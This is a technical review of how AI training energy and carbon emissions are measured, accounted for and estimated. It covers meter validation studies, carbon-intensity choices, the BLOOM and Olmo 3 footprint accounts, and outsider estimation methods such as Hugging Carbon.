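Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested CodeCarbon 3.0.1 against an energy meter at the wall socket of a workstation with an RTX 4090. The meter had no data connection, so Fischer pointed a camera at its display and used software to read the numbers. The tests covered inference with 30 image classifiers and 20 language models.

CodeCarbon's energy figures followed the same pattern as the meter's but were consistently 20 to 30 per cent too low. CodeCarbon did not measure the power supply, the cooling or other devices. Fischer also tested the method of the ML Emissions Calculator, which multiplies running time by the GPU's rated power. Its estimates ranged from 40 per cent too low to 40 per cent too high. The calculator listed 300 watts for the RTX 4090, but the workstation drew as much as 534 watts with the most demanding model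 and much less with small ones.

Kocher and colleagues compared CodeCarbon with a calibrated meter on the power supplies of a server with four H100s during training. CodeCarbon's figure was about 10 per cent too low, and it was that close partly because two errors offset each other. CodeCarbon assumed that the server's 2,000 GB of memory drew 750 watts, while the processor's sensor measured 12. This excess of about 740 watts offset most of the power that CodeCarbon left out, which was 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts in a stress test. If the same server had only 500 GB of memory, CodeCarbon would assume 188 watts for it, and its total would fall by more than 500 watts.

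Neither study trained a language model, so their percentages are a poor basis for correcting the energy figure for a large training run. A fixed conversion from GPU energy to server energy can also be inaccurate. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) fitted simple statistical models to predict a whole system's energy from NVML readings while language models generated text. The average error ranged from 28.5 to 44.2 per cent, depending on the model. Power outside the GPUs is probably steadier during training than during text generation, but a meter on the server removes the need for a conversion.

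### MLPerf and partial measurements

MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. Since 2024, entrants have also been able to report the energy used during the timed run. On large clusters, they can use power readings from the servers or racks instead of laboratory meters. They also have to include the network's energy use, but may estimate it.

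The benchmark result covers the energy used by the computing equipment during one successful run, and excludes the facility's cooling and failed attempts. For the largest language models, the benchmark covers only a small part of full pretraining. The result is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't give the energy needed to develop a model.

Measuring only part of a run can bias the result. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) examined the power measurement rules for two supercomputer rankings, the Top500 and the Green500. The least strict level allowed operators to measure as little as 1/64 of the nodes for a fifth of the middle 80 per cent of the run. The benchmark solves a large system of equations, and on GPU machines the power falls towards the end as the remaining problem shrinks, so the result can depend on which part of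 the run is measured.

On the German GPU cluster L-CSC, power averaged 59.1 kW over the whole run, 63.9 kW in the first fifth and 46.8 kW in the last. An estimate of total energy based only on the last fifth would be 21 per cent too low. The cluster's operators could have improved their reported efficiency by 23.9 per cent just by choosing a favourable measurement interval. Scogland and colleagues recommended measuring the whole run, and the rankings adopted this rule.

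Language model training has no shrinking problem of this kind, but measuring an hour of steady training misses restarts, checkpoints and evaluation, as well as any changes developers later make to the batch size or text length.

Measuring only some of the servers adds a sampling error. Scogland and colleagues found that power typically varied between nodes with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3 per cent of the mean. They calculate how many nodes an operator needs to measure for a given accuracy with 95 per cent confidence:

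n₀ = (1.96 × relative standard deviation ÷ desired accuracy)²

n = n₀ × N ÷ (n₀ + N − 1)

N is the total number of nodes. In a cluster of 128 nodes with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, an operator would need to measure 14 nodes to get within 1 per cent. If the standard deviation were 3 per cent, the operator would need to measure 28. Scogland and colleagues recommend measuring at least 16 nodes or a tenth of the total, whichever is larger.

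The formula assumes that the operator chooses nodes at random and that all of them do similar work. Choosing nodes whose chips run at low voltage would make the system look more efficient than it is. Fan speed made an even bigger difference on L-CSC, changing a node's power by more than 100 watts. In language model training, different servers may handle different layers, so a sample should include servers that handle each part of the model.

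### A measurement protocol

The example below uses invented readings. A team trains a model on 100 billion tokens with 32 H100s in four servers, and the training steps take 100 hours. Someone sees one GPU drawing 680 watts and multiplies that by 32 GPUs and 100 hours to get 2,176 kWh.

1. **Fix the boundary.** Before the run, the team decides to count the four servers from the first launch to the final checkpoint, without cooling or shared network equipment. The estimate is still 2,176 kWh, but it clearly leaves out part of what they want to measure.
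2. **Log the energy counter on every GPU.** The differences add up to 2,075 kWh, because most of the GPUs drew less than the one on the screen.
3. **Synchronise the clocks.** One server's clock was an hour fast, so its log included an idle hour before training and missed the last hour. Correcting this adds 5 kWh, for a total of 2,080 kWh.
4. **Include restarts, checkpoints and evaluation.** The GPUs spent five hours repeating steps lost in crashes, at 650 watts each, and seven hours restarting, saving and testing the model, at an average of 250 watts. This adds 160 kWh and brings the total to 2,240 kWh.
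5. **Meter the servers or the rack.** The rack's power distribution unit recorded 3,400 kWh over the same 112 hours.
6. **Calibrate the meter.** A comparison with a reference meter shows that the rack's readings are 2 per cent too high. Dividing by 1.02 lowers the total to about 3,330 kWh.
7. **Report the uncertainty.** The team estimates that an error of 1.5 per cent remains after calibration, so it reports 3,330 ± 50 kWh.
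8. **Divide by the useful result.** For 100 billion tokens, the servers used 0.12 joules per token. The first estimate would have given 0.078.

The token count in the last step should leave out repeated work. The GPUs processed about 105 billion tokens, but 5 billion of these were repeats after crashes. Dividing the energy by 105 billion would make the run look more efficient than it was.

If the rack has no meter, administrators can use the server's management controller to estimate the power that the GPU and processor sensors miss. Kocher and colleagues measured this missing power when their server was idle and again during a stress test. Adding the idle figure to the sensor readings gave totals up to 8.9 per cent too low, and adding the stress-test figure gave totals up to 3.6 per cent too high. Using both figures therefore gives a range for the total. Administrators should take these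 measurements at normal training temperatures, because a hotter GPU uses more energy for the same computation, as The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026) points out.

Training methods that need different amounts of text to reach the same quality are better compared by the energy each uses to reach a chosen training or validation loss than by energy per token. A method that uses 5 per cent more energy per token but needs 10 per cent fewer tokens uses about 5.5 per cent less energy overall. Loss fluctuates, so *Minibatch persistency* counts a target as reached only when two evaluations in a row are at or below it. It excludes evaluation energy from its comparisons because both methods need the same evaluations, but a full account of a run should include it.

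The result of an energy comparison can depend heavily on the target that training has to reach. *Minibatch persistency* compared ordinary training with using each batch four times, on a language model with 49 million parameters. With the largest batches, reusing each batch took 44 per cent more GPU energy than ordinary training to reach an easy target. In a later set of runs with a harder target, it took 12 per cent less. The two sets of runs used mostly different GPUs, so the target may not explain the whole difference.

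These figures cover only the GPUs, but running times can be used to estimate how much the rest of the server could change them. For the easy target, reuse took 1.40 times as long and used 1.44 times as much GPU energy. If the other components draw constant power, they use 1.40 times as much energy, so the ratio for the whole server must be between 1.40 and 1.44.

### The cost of measuring

Reading a sensor can change the power it measures. *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, a poster from RWTH Aachen University, describes tests on a server with four NVIDIA GPUs and a precise external meter. The server's total power changed when software began reading the processor and GPU sensors, even when the server was otherwise idle. Reading sensors can increase power by giving the processor extra work, but in one test power fell when the readings began because the GPU lowered its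 clock speed.

The poster gives no general percentage for this effect. A team can measure it during calibration by running the same load with the logger on and then off while an external meter records the power. Reading the energy counter once a minute should disturb the system much less than polling power ten times a second. Calling NVML from a program that is already running also avoids starting nvidia-smi for every reading.

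Measurement can also take a long time. *PowerSensor3* tested 5,120 combinations of code and clock speed for one GPU program. This took 38 minutes with a fast external sensor, but would have taken about two hours with the GPU's own sensor because each combination would have had to run for longer. For *Minibatch persistency*, a single energy measurement required a whole server, which meant waiting about 16 hours in the cluster's queue.

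## How does energy become emissions, and which runs should be counted?

The usual estimate of a training run's emissions has two parts:

emissions = facility energy × carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It is measured in CO2-equivalent, which converts gases such as methane into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Embodied emissions come from making the hardware, and each run is assigned a share in proportion to its GPU-hours.

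Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 80,000 kWh, including cooling and other overheads. Published accounts of training use different carbon intensities to convert energy into emissions. *OLMo* (2024), the report on a predecessor of Olmo 3, gives 0.024 kg per kWh for hydropower. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat used 0.057 for the French grid in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023). Morrison, Smith and Strubell used 0.332 for a utility in Texas, and *LLaMA* (2023) used the US average of 0.385. The coal-heavy value below is only illustrative.

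| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity | Emissions from 80,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 0.024 kg/kWh | 1.9 tonnes |
| French grid | 0.057 kg/kWh | 4.6 tonnes |
| Austin Energy, Texas | 0.332 kg/kWh | 26.6 tonnes |
| US average | 0.385 kg/kWh | 30.8 tonnes |
| Coal-heavy grid (illustrative) | 0.8 kg/kWh | 64 tonnes |

A run that uses more energy can therefore emit much less. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) lists two versions of OLMo 7B. The original used 149 MWh on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydropower, and the other used 114 MWh elsewhere. The paper reports zero emissions for the original and 70 tonnes for the other, which implies about 0.61 kg per kWh. *OLMo* gives 3.54 tonnes for the original, based on 0.024 kg per kWh. The zero counts only fuel burned at the power station, while the 0.024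 presumably also covers building the dams and the gases that reservoirs release.

*LLaMA* calculates every model's emissions using the average carbon intensity of US electricity, as if they had all been trained in the same data centre. On that basis, BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained in France, would have emitted about 180 tonnes instead of 27. The higher figure is useful for comparing BLOOM's efficiency with that of other models because it removes the effect of location, but it is not an estimate of what BLOOM emitted.

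### Average or marginal intensity

Average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. Marginal intensity covers only the power stations that respond when demand changes. Suppose a grid gets 60 per cent of its electricity from nuclear and wind, with almost no emissions, and 40 per cent from gas at 0.45 kg per kWh. The average intensity is 0.18 kg per kWh. If gas plants meet any extra demand, the marginal intensity is 0.45 kg per kWh. A run that uses 80,000 kWh then emits 14 tonnes using average intensity and 36 tonnes using marginal intensity.

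Average intensity gives each user a share of the actual emissions. If every customer on this grid used the marginal figure, their reported emissions would add up to 2.5 times the real total. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) also argues that average intensity is transparent and verifiable. Marginal intensity is harder to check because it depends on what the power stations would have done if demand had been different.

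The case for marginal intensity is strongest when someone is deciding where or when to run a job. At midday, solar power may lower the average intensity while gas plants still meet any extra demand, so moving a job to that time might not reduce emissions. *CATS* (2026), a simulator for scheduling AI jobs, uses marginal rates for this reason. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) notes that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules, also recommends them for measuring the effect of actions that change electricity use.

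For a finished training run, average intensity is usually the better choice, because the aim is to assign emissions rather than predict the effect of a decision. Even for decisions, today's marginal rate is incomplete because it is based on existing plants, and a large data centre that operates for many years may lead companies to build new power stations.

### Annual or hourly data

*LiteCast* (2025) reports that carbon intensity can vary about threefold over time on a single grid and tenfold between regions. *Ichnos+* (2026), which estimates the footprint of scientific computing, recommends using the most detailed data available for the time and place.

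Using hourly carbon intensity instead of an average matters more for short jobs. Suppose a grid emits 0.2 kg per kWh during eight sunny hours and 0.5 during the other 16, for a daily average of 0.4. For a run that draws constant power for three weeks, both methods give the same total. An eight-hour fine-tuning job could run entirely at 0.2 or entirely at 0.5, so the daily average would overstate its emissions by a factor of two in the first case and understate them by a fifth in the second. Even for long runs, the annual average can be wrong if the grid is unusually clean or dirty that season.

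Annual figures are easier to find and to compare between organisations. Hourly figures also require an hourly log of the job's energy use, which a single total from the energy counter doesn't provide.

### The local grid or purchased certificates

Companies can buy certificates that represent renewable electricity generated elsewhere. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes two ways of accounting for them. The location-based method uses the average emissions intensity of the local grid and ignores certificates. The market-based method assigns emissions according to the electricity a company has contracted to buy. The current rules require companies to report both figures where contracts exist.

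If a developer in Texas buys solar certificates for 80,000 kWh, it can report zero market-based emissions for the example run, but its location-based emissions are still 26.6 tonnes. Under the current rules, the solar panels don't have to generate electricity during the hours when the GPUs use it. Supporters say this flexibility makes it easier to take part, which encourages companies to buy clean energy. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reports the criticism that certificates let technology companies understate their data centres' emissions.

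The GHG Protocol has proposed that large organisations match their electricity use hour by hour with power that could plausibly reach them. If solar power covered only 40 per cent of the run's use, the other 48,000 kWh would cause about 16 tonnes of emissions at the Texas average. The reported figure would probably be higher, because the proposal replaces that average with a factor for unclaimed or fossil-fuel electricity.

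Supporters say hourly matching would make claims more accurate and help finance new clean generation. Opponents worry about administrative costs and expect companies to buy less clean energy. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22 per cent of respondents to the consultation, and 12 per cent of businesses, strongly favoured the proposal. In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several approaches. The new standard is expected in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

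Some companies already track electricity this way. According to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026), Google uses certificates that record the hour of generation.

The location-based figure is more informative for comparing training runs, because a market-based figure can fall to zero through a purchase that changes neither the run nor the grid that supplies it.

### Emissions from making the hardware

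Estimates of embodied emissions are much rougher than measurements of electricity. Luccioni and colleagues had no figure from NVIDIA for the A100s that trained BLOOM, so they took 2,500 kg for a comparable server without GPUs and added 150 kg for each GPU, a lower-bound estimate. A server with eight GPUs then comes to 3,700 kg, or about 0.010 kg per GPU-hour when spread over six years at 85 per cent use.

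Morrison, Na and colleagues assumed the same 3,700 kg for servers with H100s, but a life of four years:

3,700 kg ÷ 8 GPUs ÷ 35,000 hours ≈ 0.013 kg per GPU-hour

This assumes that the GPUs work for every hour of those four years. If they worked only half the time, each working hour's share would double.

Manufacturing emissions of 0.013 kg per GPU-hour add about 0.8 tonnes to the example run of 59,000 GPU-hours. Their share of the total rises as the electricity gets cleaner, from 3 per cent in Texas to 14 per cent on the French grid and 29 per cent on hydropower.

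Other estimates are several times higher. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, modelled servers component by component. For GPT-4, they estimated 3,300 tonnes of embodied emissions over 57 million A100-hours, or 0.058 kg per GPU-hour. At that rate, the example run's embodied emissions would be 3.4 tonnes. Across the models they studied, hardware accounted for 12 to 58 per cent of the training footprint, with a median of 23 per cent.

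They also warn that replacing GPUs sooner can shift emissions instead of removing them. A newer chip may use less electricity for the same work, but a shorter life spreads the emissions from making each chip over fewer hours.

### Four totals for BLOOM

The BLOOM study was an early attempt to count more than the electricity used by the final run. Training took 118 days on the Jean Zay computer cluster in France and used 1.08 million GPU-hours. Luccioni and colleagues counted the electricity for training itself, the electricity for keeping the servers and infrastructure running, and manufacturing. They also estimated the emissions of the whole research project that produced BLOOM.

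| What the total includes | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the final run, calculated from the GPUs' rated power | 24.7 tonnes |
| The above, plus idle servers, network, storage and cooling | 39.3 tonnes |
| The above, plus manufacturing | 50.5 tonnes |
| The whole project, including smaller models and tests | 123.8 tonnes |

The first figure assumes that the GPUs drew their full rated power, an assumption that monitor readings encourage. The researchers could not record power throughout the run, so they multiplied the GPU-hours by the A100's rated 400 watts, which gave 433 MWh. They noted that GPU utilisation was near 100 per cent, but the Samsung SDS measurements showed that a GPU can draw very different amounts of power at 100 per cent utilisation.

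They did measure the cluster's power in three states. Networking, storage and cooling drew 27 kW with the servers off, idle servers added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. Over 118 days, that is about 570 MWh. The published total is 690 MWh, the sum of the 433 MWh and 257 MWh of idle and infrastructure energy. The 433 MWh is based on the GPUs' rated power, which already includes their idle draw, so the published total counts that draw twice. If the measured power was typical of the whole run, the electricity emissions were about 32 tonnes rather than 39.

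Estimated emissions from idle consumption also changed, from 45 of 81 tonnes in *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, to 14.6 of 50.5 tonnes in the later study.

Assuming the wrong electricity grid can cause an even larger error. Morand and colleagues used their general method to estimate BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, and they attribute the difference to their assumptions about its location and electricity supply.

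### The Olmo 3 account

Morrison, Smith and Strubell accounted for the development of Olmo 3 in more detail. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models each come in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Both versions share the compute-intensive early stages of training.

The researchers recorded GPU power several times a second on a cluster of H100s in Texas. They applied the overhead factors described earlier, 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2, and converted the energy to emissions at 0.332 kg per kWh. They then added hardware emissions at 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. In total, development used about 12.3 GWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes.

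| Part of the account | GPU-hours | Emissions | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 647 tonnes | 15% |
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 6.85 million | 2,757 tonnes | 65% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 4.87 million | 675 tonnes | 16% |
| Manufacturing | – | 172 tonnes | 4% |

Leaving out synthetic data, development took 82.2 per cent of the GPU-hours. It was the largest part of every stage:

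| Stage | All GPU-hours | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 4,074,000 | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2,481,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 67,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 503,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating text | 910,000 | 91.3% |

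Pretraining has the lowest share because its final runs are large. The 32-billion-parameter model's pretraining run used 1,423 MWh, or 73 per cent of the energy used by all the final runs. The later stages have short final runs, but developers try many versions of each.

The paper compares the 82.2 per cent with "∼50%" in the earlier study by Morrison, Na and colleagues, but that 50 per cent compares development with the final runs rather than with the total. Development emitted 159 tonnes and the final runs 312, so development was about a third of the total. It used 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41 per cent. On the same basis, development's share roughly doubled between the two studies.

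Morrison, Smith and Strubell also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs made up 10 to 23 per cent of research and development computing costs at three AI companies. The estimate is consistent with the Olmo 3 result, but it measures spending, and a company's total can include research that never contributes to a particular model.

The synthetic-data figure is less certain than the rest. The developers generated the data on the Frontier supercomputer and assumed 200 watts for each processor die. The published emissions match this calculation:

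4.87 million hours × 0.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 × 0.332 kg/kWh ≈ 675 tonnes

Frontier is in Tennessee, but the calculation uses the carbon intensity and overhead factors for the Texas cluster. Using Frontier's own figures could change the result substantially.

The same account puts water consumption at 15.9 million litres. Generating electricity accounted for nearly all of it, at 1.29 litres per kWh, because the Texas data centre's closed cooling system evaporates no water. The 80,000 kWh example would consume about 103,000 litres at that rate, or 248,000 at the 3.10 litres per kWh that Morrison, Na and colleagues used for a cluster in Iowa. Evaporative cooling would add to these figures. Water consumption is much smaller than withdrawal, which includes water that returns to its source. Rottenberg and colleagues cite global estimates for data centres in 2023 of 560 billion litres consumed and 5,500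 billion withdrawn.

### Equal GPU-hours, unequal energy

GPU-hours alone can't stand in for energy, because GPUs in the same reinforcement learning run can draw very different amounts of power. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For Olmo 3, the GPUs that generated the attempts drew about 600 watts each, while a separate group that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts each because they were idle about 75 per cent of the time.

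In the final run for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, both groups used 2,853 GPU-hours:

| Work | GPU-hours | Facility energy | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 2,853 | 3,575 kWh | 600 W |
| Updating the model | 2,853 | 768 kWh | 129 W |

The last column shows the facility energy divided by the GPU-hours and by the overhead factor of 2.09. A customer who rents by the GPU-hour would pay the same for both groups, although by this calculation one used 4.7 times as much energy.

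The real ratio is probably smaller, because the fixed overhead factor understates the energy of servers whose GPUs are mostly waiting. The 600 watts is also an estimate. The published energy for generation implies a power draw of 600 watts for all four final models, which suggests that the researchers applied one value instead of measuring each run.

Generation took an even larger share of the energy for the Think model, whose attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens. It used 87 per cent of the energy in the stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Those stages used 98,464 kWh, 17 times as much as the corresponding stages for Instruct. Counting only pretraining would miss this difference, because the two versions share the same pretraining run.

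### What belongs to training?

A narrow boundary covers only the runs that produced the released model. It suits comparisons between models or training methods, since outsiders can often find the hardware, running time and location of a final run. It also avoids attributing emissions from research that helped several models to just one of them. BLOOM's developers released some of the smaller models they trained during the project, so adding the whole project's footprint to separate footprints for those models would count the same energy twice.

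Counting development runs as well as final runs gives a better estimate of what it took to create a model. The Olmo 3 developers needed experiments to choose their final settings, and the final runs account for less than a sixth of the total emissions. Including development also removes an incentive to label energy-intensive work as an experiment.

The line between final runs and development runs can be arbitrary. For one stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the developers ran fine-tuning twice with different settings and merged the results. Each run used about 12,400 kWh, and both count as final runs. If the developers had kept only the better one, the other would have counted as development, even though the total energy use would have been the same.

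Even a narrow account should include the steps that a final run repeats after a crash, because developers could not have finished the model without them. Runs that they abandon because of a poor design count as development.

Emissions from synthetic data are harder to assign. Generating the data for Olmo 3 caused slightly more emissions than all the final runs, so excluding it would miss a major source. But other developers may reuse the data for years, so nobody knows in advance how many models should share its emissions. A developer who downloads existing data uses almost no energy to obtain it, although someone else used energy to create it. It is clearest to report data generation separately and say whether the data was new.

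**Idle reserved machines** should count when a project prevents others from using them. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports that an idle machine used 84 per cent as much energy as one training experiment and 73 per cent as much as another over the same lengths of time. These percentages are specific to that machine and those jobs, but they show how much an account can miss if it covers only the time when the training program is running. When spare machines serve many projects, the operator can divide their energy use among users by GPU-hours.

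Manufacturing emissions have already occurred by the time a run begins, which is a reason to leave them out when deciding whether to use an existing cluster. But developers buy GPUs to train models, so a full account should include a share of these emissions. Otherwise, a developer who replaces hardware every two years would appear to have reduced emissions whenever the new chips used less electricity, regardless of how much was emitted in making them.

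## How do outsiders estimate training energy, and what must developers disclose?

Few people outside a company can read its energy counters or rack meters, and power readings are seldom available months or years after a run, as Newkirk and colleagues point out. Outsiders have to estimate training energy from what developers publish, which may be GPU-hours, the GPU type or only the model's size.

### GPU-hours and rated power

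The usual estimate is:

energy = GPU-hours × TDP × PUE

Thermal design power (TDP) is the manufacturer's rating for the maximum sustained power of a chip or server. Meta estimates the footprint of its Llama models from GPU-hours and chip TDP, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Luccioni and colleagues also used the A100's rated power for BLOOM.

For the 7-billion-parameter example, 59,000 H100-hours at 700 watts and a PUE of 1.2 come to about 50,000 kWh. The earlier calculation gave 80,000 kWh because it also included the rest of the computing equipment.

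Some estimates use the server's 10.2 kW rating instead, which covers the processors and fans but assumes that everything runs at full power.

Newkirk and colleagues tested both versions in June 2025, using the Brookhaven measurements and results that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to MLPerf. Even the most demanding of the nine training runs averaged only 7.79 kW per server, or 76 per cent of the server's rating. Adding up the ratings of the server's eight GPUs alone would underestimate that average by 28 per cent. The paper's text gives an average error in energy across the runs of 27 per cent for chip TDP and 37 per cent for server TDP, but a chart in the same paper shows 22 and 42 per cent.

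They also fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from its arithmetic:

power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of FLOPs each server performs per training step. Idle power is 1.86 kW, α is 5.11 and β is 6.89 kW for language models. The average error was about 11.4 per cent, and 5.4 per cent on four runs left out of the fitting.

The number of FLOPs per step has little effect on the formula's estimate. With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the published errors, the estimate rises only from 7.0 kW at 10¹⁵ FLOPs per step to 7.3 kW at 10¹⁹. Most of the improvement over TDP-based estimates therefore comes from knowing how much power a busy server draws.

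The evidence is also narrow. All nine runs used servers with eight H100s, and the largest used 512 GPUs for less than an hour, whereas developers train the biggest models on tens of thousands. Two of the runs fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same number of FLOPs per server in each step. The formula predicts the same power per server for both, but the average was 7.73 kW in the run with eight servers and 5.91 kW in the run with 64. The larger run took only about two minutes, so startup may have been a substantial part of it.

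The table applies each method to the example run.

| Method | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip TDP | 59,000 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 1.2 | 50,000 kWh |
| Formula fitted to measurements | 7,375 server-hours × 7.3 kW × 1.2 | 65,000 kWh |
| Measured GPU power and overhead factors | 59,000 GPU-hours × 0.65 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 | 80,000 kWh |
| Server TDP | 7,375 server-hours × 10.2 kW × 1.2 | 90,000 kWh |

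### Starting from FLOPs

If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text but no GPU-hours, the 6N rule gives the FLOPs. An outsider can then estimate the time:

GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × efficiency × 3,600)

Efficiency here is the share of peak speed that the GPUs reach. Outsiders usually have to assume a value for it, and their estimate is inversely proportional to that value.

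Morand and colleagues derived an efficiency of 27 per cent from 119 models for which they had both FLOPs and reported GPU-hours. They excluded 19 whose implied efficiency was above 100 per cent or below 10 per cent, often because the FLOPs of a fine-tuned model included the training of its base model. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) assume 45 per cent for H100s and 35 per cent for A100s. The table applies these values to the example run of 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, with 650 watts per GPU and the same overhead factors as before.

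| Assumed efficiency | Where the value comes from | GPU-hours | Facility energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Morand and colleagues, low case | 118,000 | 160,000 kWh |
| 27% | Morand and colleagues, main case | 87,000 | 119,000 kWh |
| 35% | Morand and colleagues, high case | 67,000 | 91,000 kWh |
| 45% | Wang and colleagues, H100 | 52,000 | 71,000 kWh |

Even 27 per cent can be too high an assumption. Beam's training averaged about 13 per cent of peak once restarts and repeated work were included, so an outsider who assumed 27 per cent would estimate less than half the GPU-hours it actually used.

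### How few developers publish the inputs

Morand and colleagues used both methods to study trends in training. They started with 897 models in Epoch AI's database of notable AI systems, but the database gave both the training time and the number of GPUs for only 131 of them (15 per cent). The FLOP method added another 103, so they could estimate the energy for about a quarter of the models.

They found that training energy grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though chips became more efficient. According to their fitted line, it doubled roughly every 2.2 years. But release date accounts for only 32 per cent of the variation, since developers still train small models alongside very large ones. The missing three quarters of the database could also have followed a different trend.

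The assumed efficiency affects the trend less than it affects a single estimate. Changing the assumption to 20 or 35 per cent moved the average training time by between 10 and 17 per cent, because more than half of the 234 models had reported GPU-hours and could be included without it. When a model's estimate does depend on the assumption, lowering it from 27 to 20 per cent increases the estimated training time by 35 per cent.

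*Hugging Carbon* found even less information about the 5,227 models it covers, all with more than 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models:

| Information published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 955 | 18.3% |
| Number of devices | 414 | 7.9% |
| Training emissions | 292 | 5.6% |
| Running time | 179 | 3.4% |
| Electricity in MWh | 15 | 0.3% |

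*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) also reports that the AI industry has become less transparent about its environmental impact and lacks standards that cover energy, water and emissions together.

### Hugging Carbon

Wang and colleagues estimate that training these 5,227 models emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. The total covers only the runs that produced the released models. It leaves out experiments and failed runs, which caused most of the emissions in the Olmo 3 account.

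Their general formula is:

emissions = FLOPs × (GPU power ÷ GPU speed) × PUE × runtime factor × carbon intensity

Wang and colleagues multiply both the GPU's rated power and its peak speed by the same efficiency, so efficiency cancels out of the formula. This assumes that a GPU running at 20 per cent of its peak speed also draws 20 per cent of its rated power. Enskat and Wiesner's benchmark showed that GPUs draw much more than that.

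The runtime factor has to make up for this. It is at least 1 and covers restarts, debugging, warm-up and communication delays. Wang and colleagues apply one value to all models but do not publish it. With a factor of 1, the example run would use about 20,000 kWh on H100s. The factor would have to be 2.5 to match the 50,000 kWh estimated from GPU-hours and chip TDP at 40 per cent efficiency.

When Wang and colleagues know or can assume the hardware, they use a more detailed calculation in which efficiency does matter. For an H100, they assume 600 watts and 45 per cent efficiency, add 20 per cent for the server's other components and 350 watts per server, and apply a PUE of 1.2. This gives about 48,000 kWh for the example run, 40 per cent below the earlier estimate of 80,000. The result is lower mainly because they add only about 27 per cent to GPU power for other computing equipment, whereas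 Epoch AI's factor adds 74 per cent.

They sort the models into three tiers according to what the developers published:

| Tier | Information available | Share of estimated emissions | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and GPU-hours, or reliable FLOPs | 33% | 5–15% |
| 2 | FLOPs, but not the hardware or running time | 60% | 40–70% |
| 3 | The number of parameters at most | 7% | 90–150% |

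The number of parameters is a weak basis for estimating training energy. GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM all have 175 or 176 billion parameters, but Rottenberg and colleagues collected training energy figures of 1,287, 324 and 433 MWh, respectively.

Wang and colleagues tested the lower tiers by hiding some of the information about well-documented models. Half of the estimates were wrong by more than 57 per cent when the researchers kept the FLOPs, and by more than 99 per cent when they kept only the number of parameters.

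They also compared their estimates with the emissions that developers had published for 292 models, after trimming the extreme errors. The median error was 32 per cent. About 74 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure, and about 18 per cent were off by more than a factor of three. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with a published figure of 8,930, and 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, compared with a published figure of 1,900.

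Agreement with these published figures doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because many of the figures are themselves estimated from GPU-hours and rated power. These include Meta's figures and the one used for BLOOM, which is the lowest of BLOOM's four published totals. With electricity data for only 15 models, a test against measured energy would cover very few models.

Wang and colleagues attribute 66 per cent of the uncertainty to the FLOP count, 27 per cent to the hardware and running time, and 7 per cent to the electricity grid. But these shares mostly reflect their assumed errors of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Squaring those errors and dividing each square by their sum gives 64, 29 and 7 per cent.

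### Two estimates for GPT-4

OpenAI has not published the energy used to train GPT-4, and two estimates differ more than fourfold. Morand and colleagues made one, and the other comes from an earlier study that Rottenberg and colleagues cite without giving its assumptions.

| | Morand and colleagues | Estimate cited by Rottenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 57 million A100-hours | Not given |
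| Facility energy | 32.8 GWh | 7.2 GWh |
| Emissions from electricity | 12,200 tonnes | 3,088 tonnes |
| Implied carbon intensity | 0.37 kg/kWh | 0.43 kg/kWh |
| Emissions from manufacturing | 3,300 tonnes | Apparently none |

Grid carbon intensity cannot explain the gap, because the lower estimate uses the higher intensity. Manufacturing adds to the difference in emissions but not in energy.

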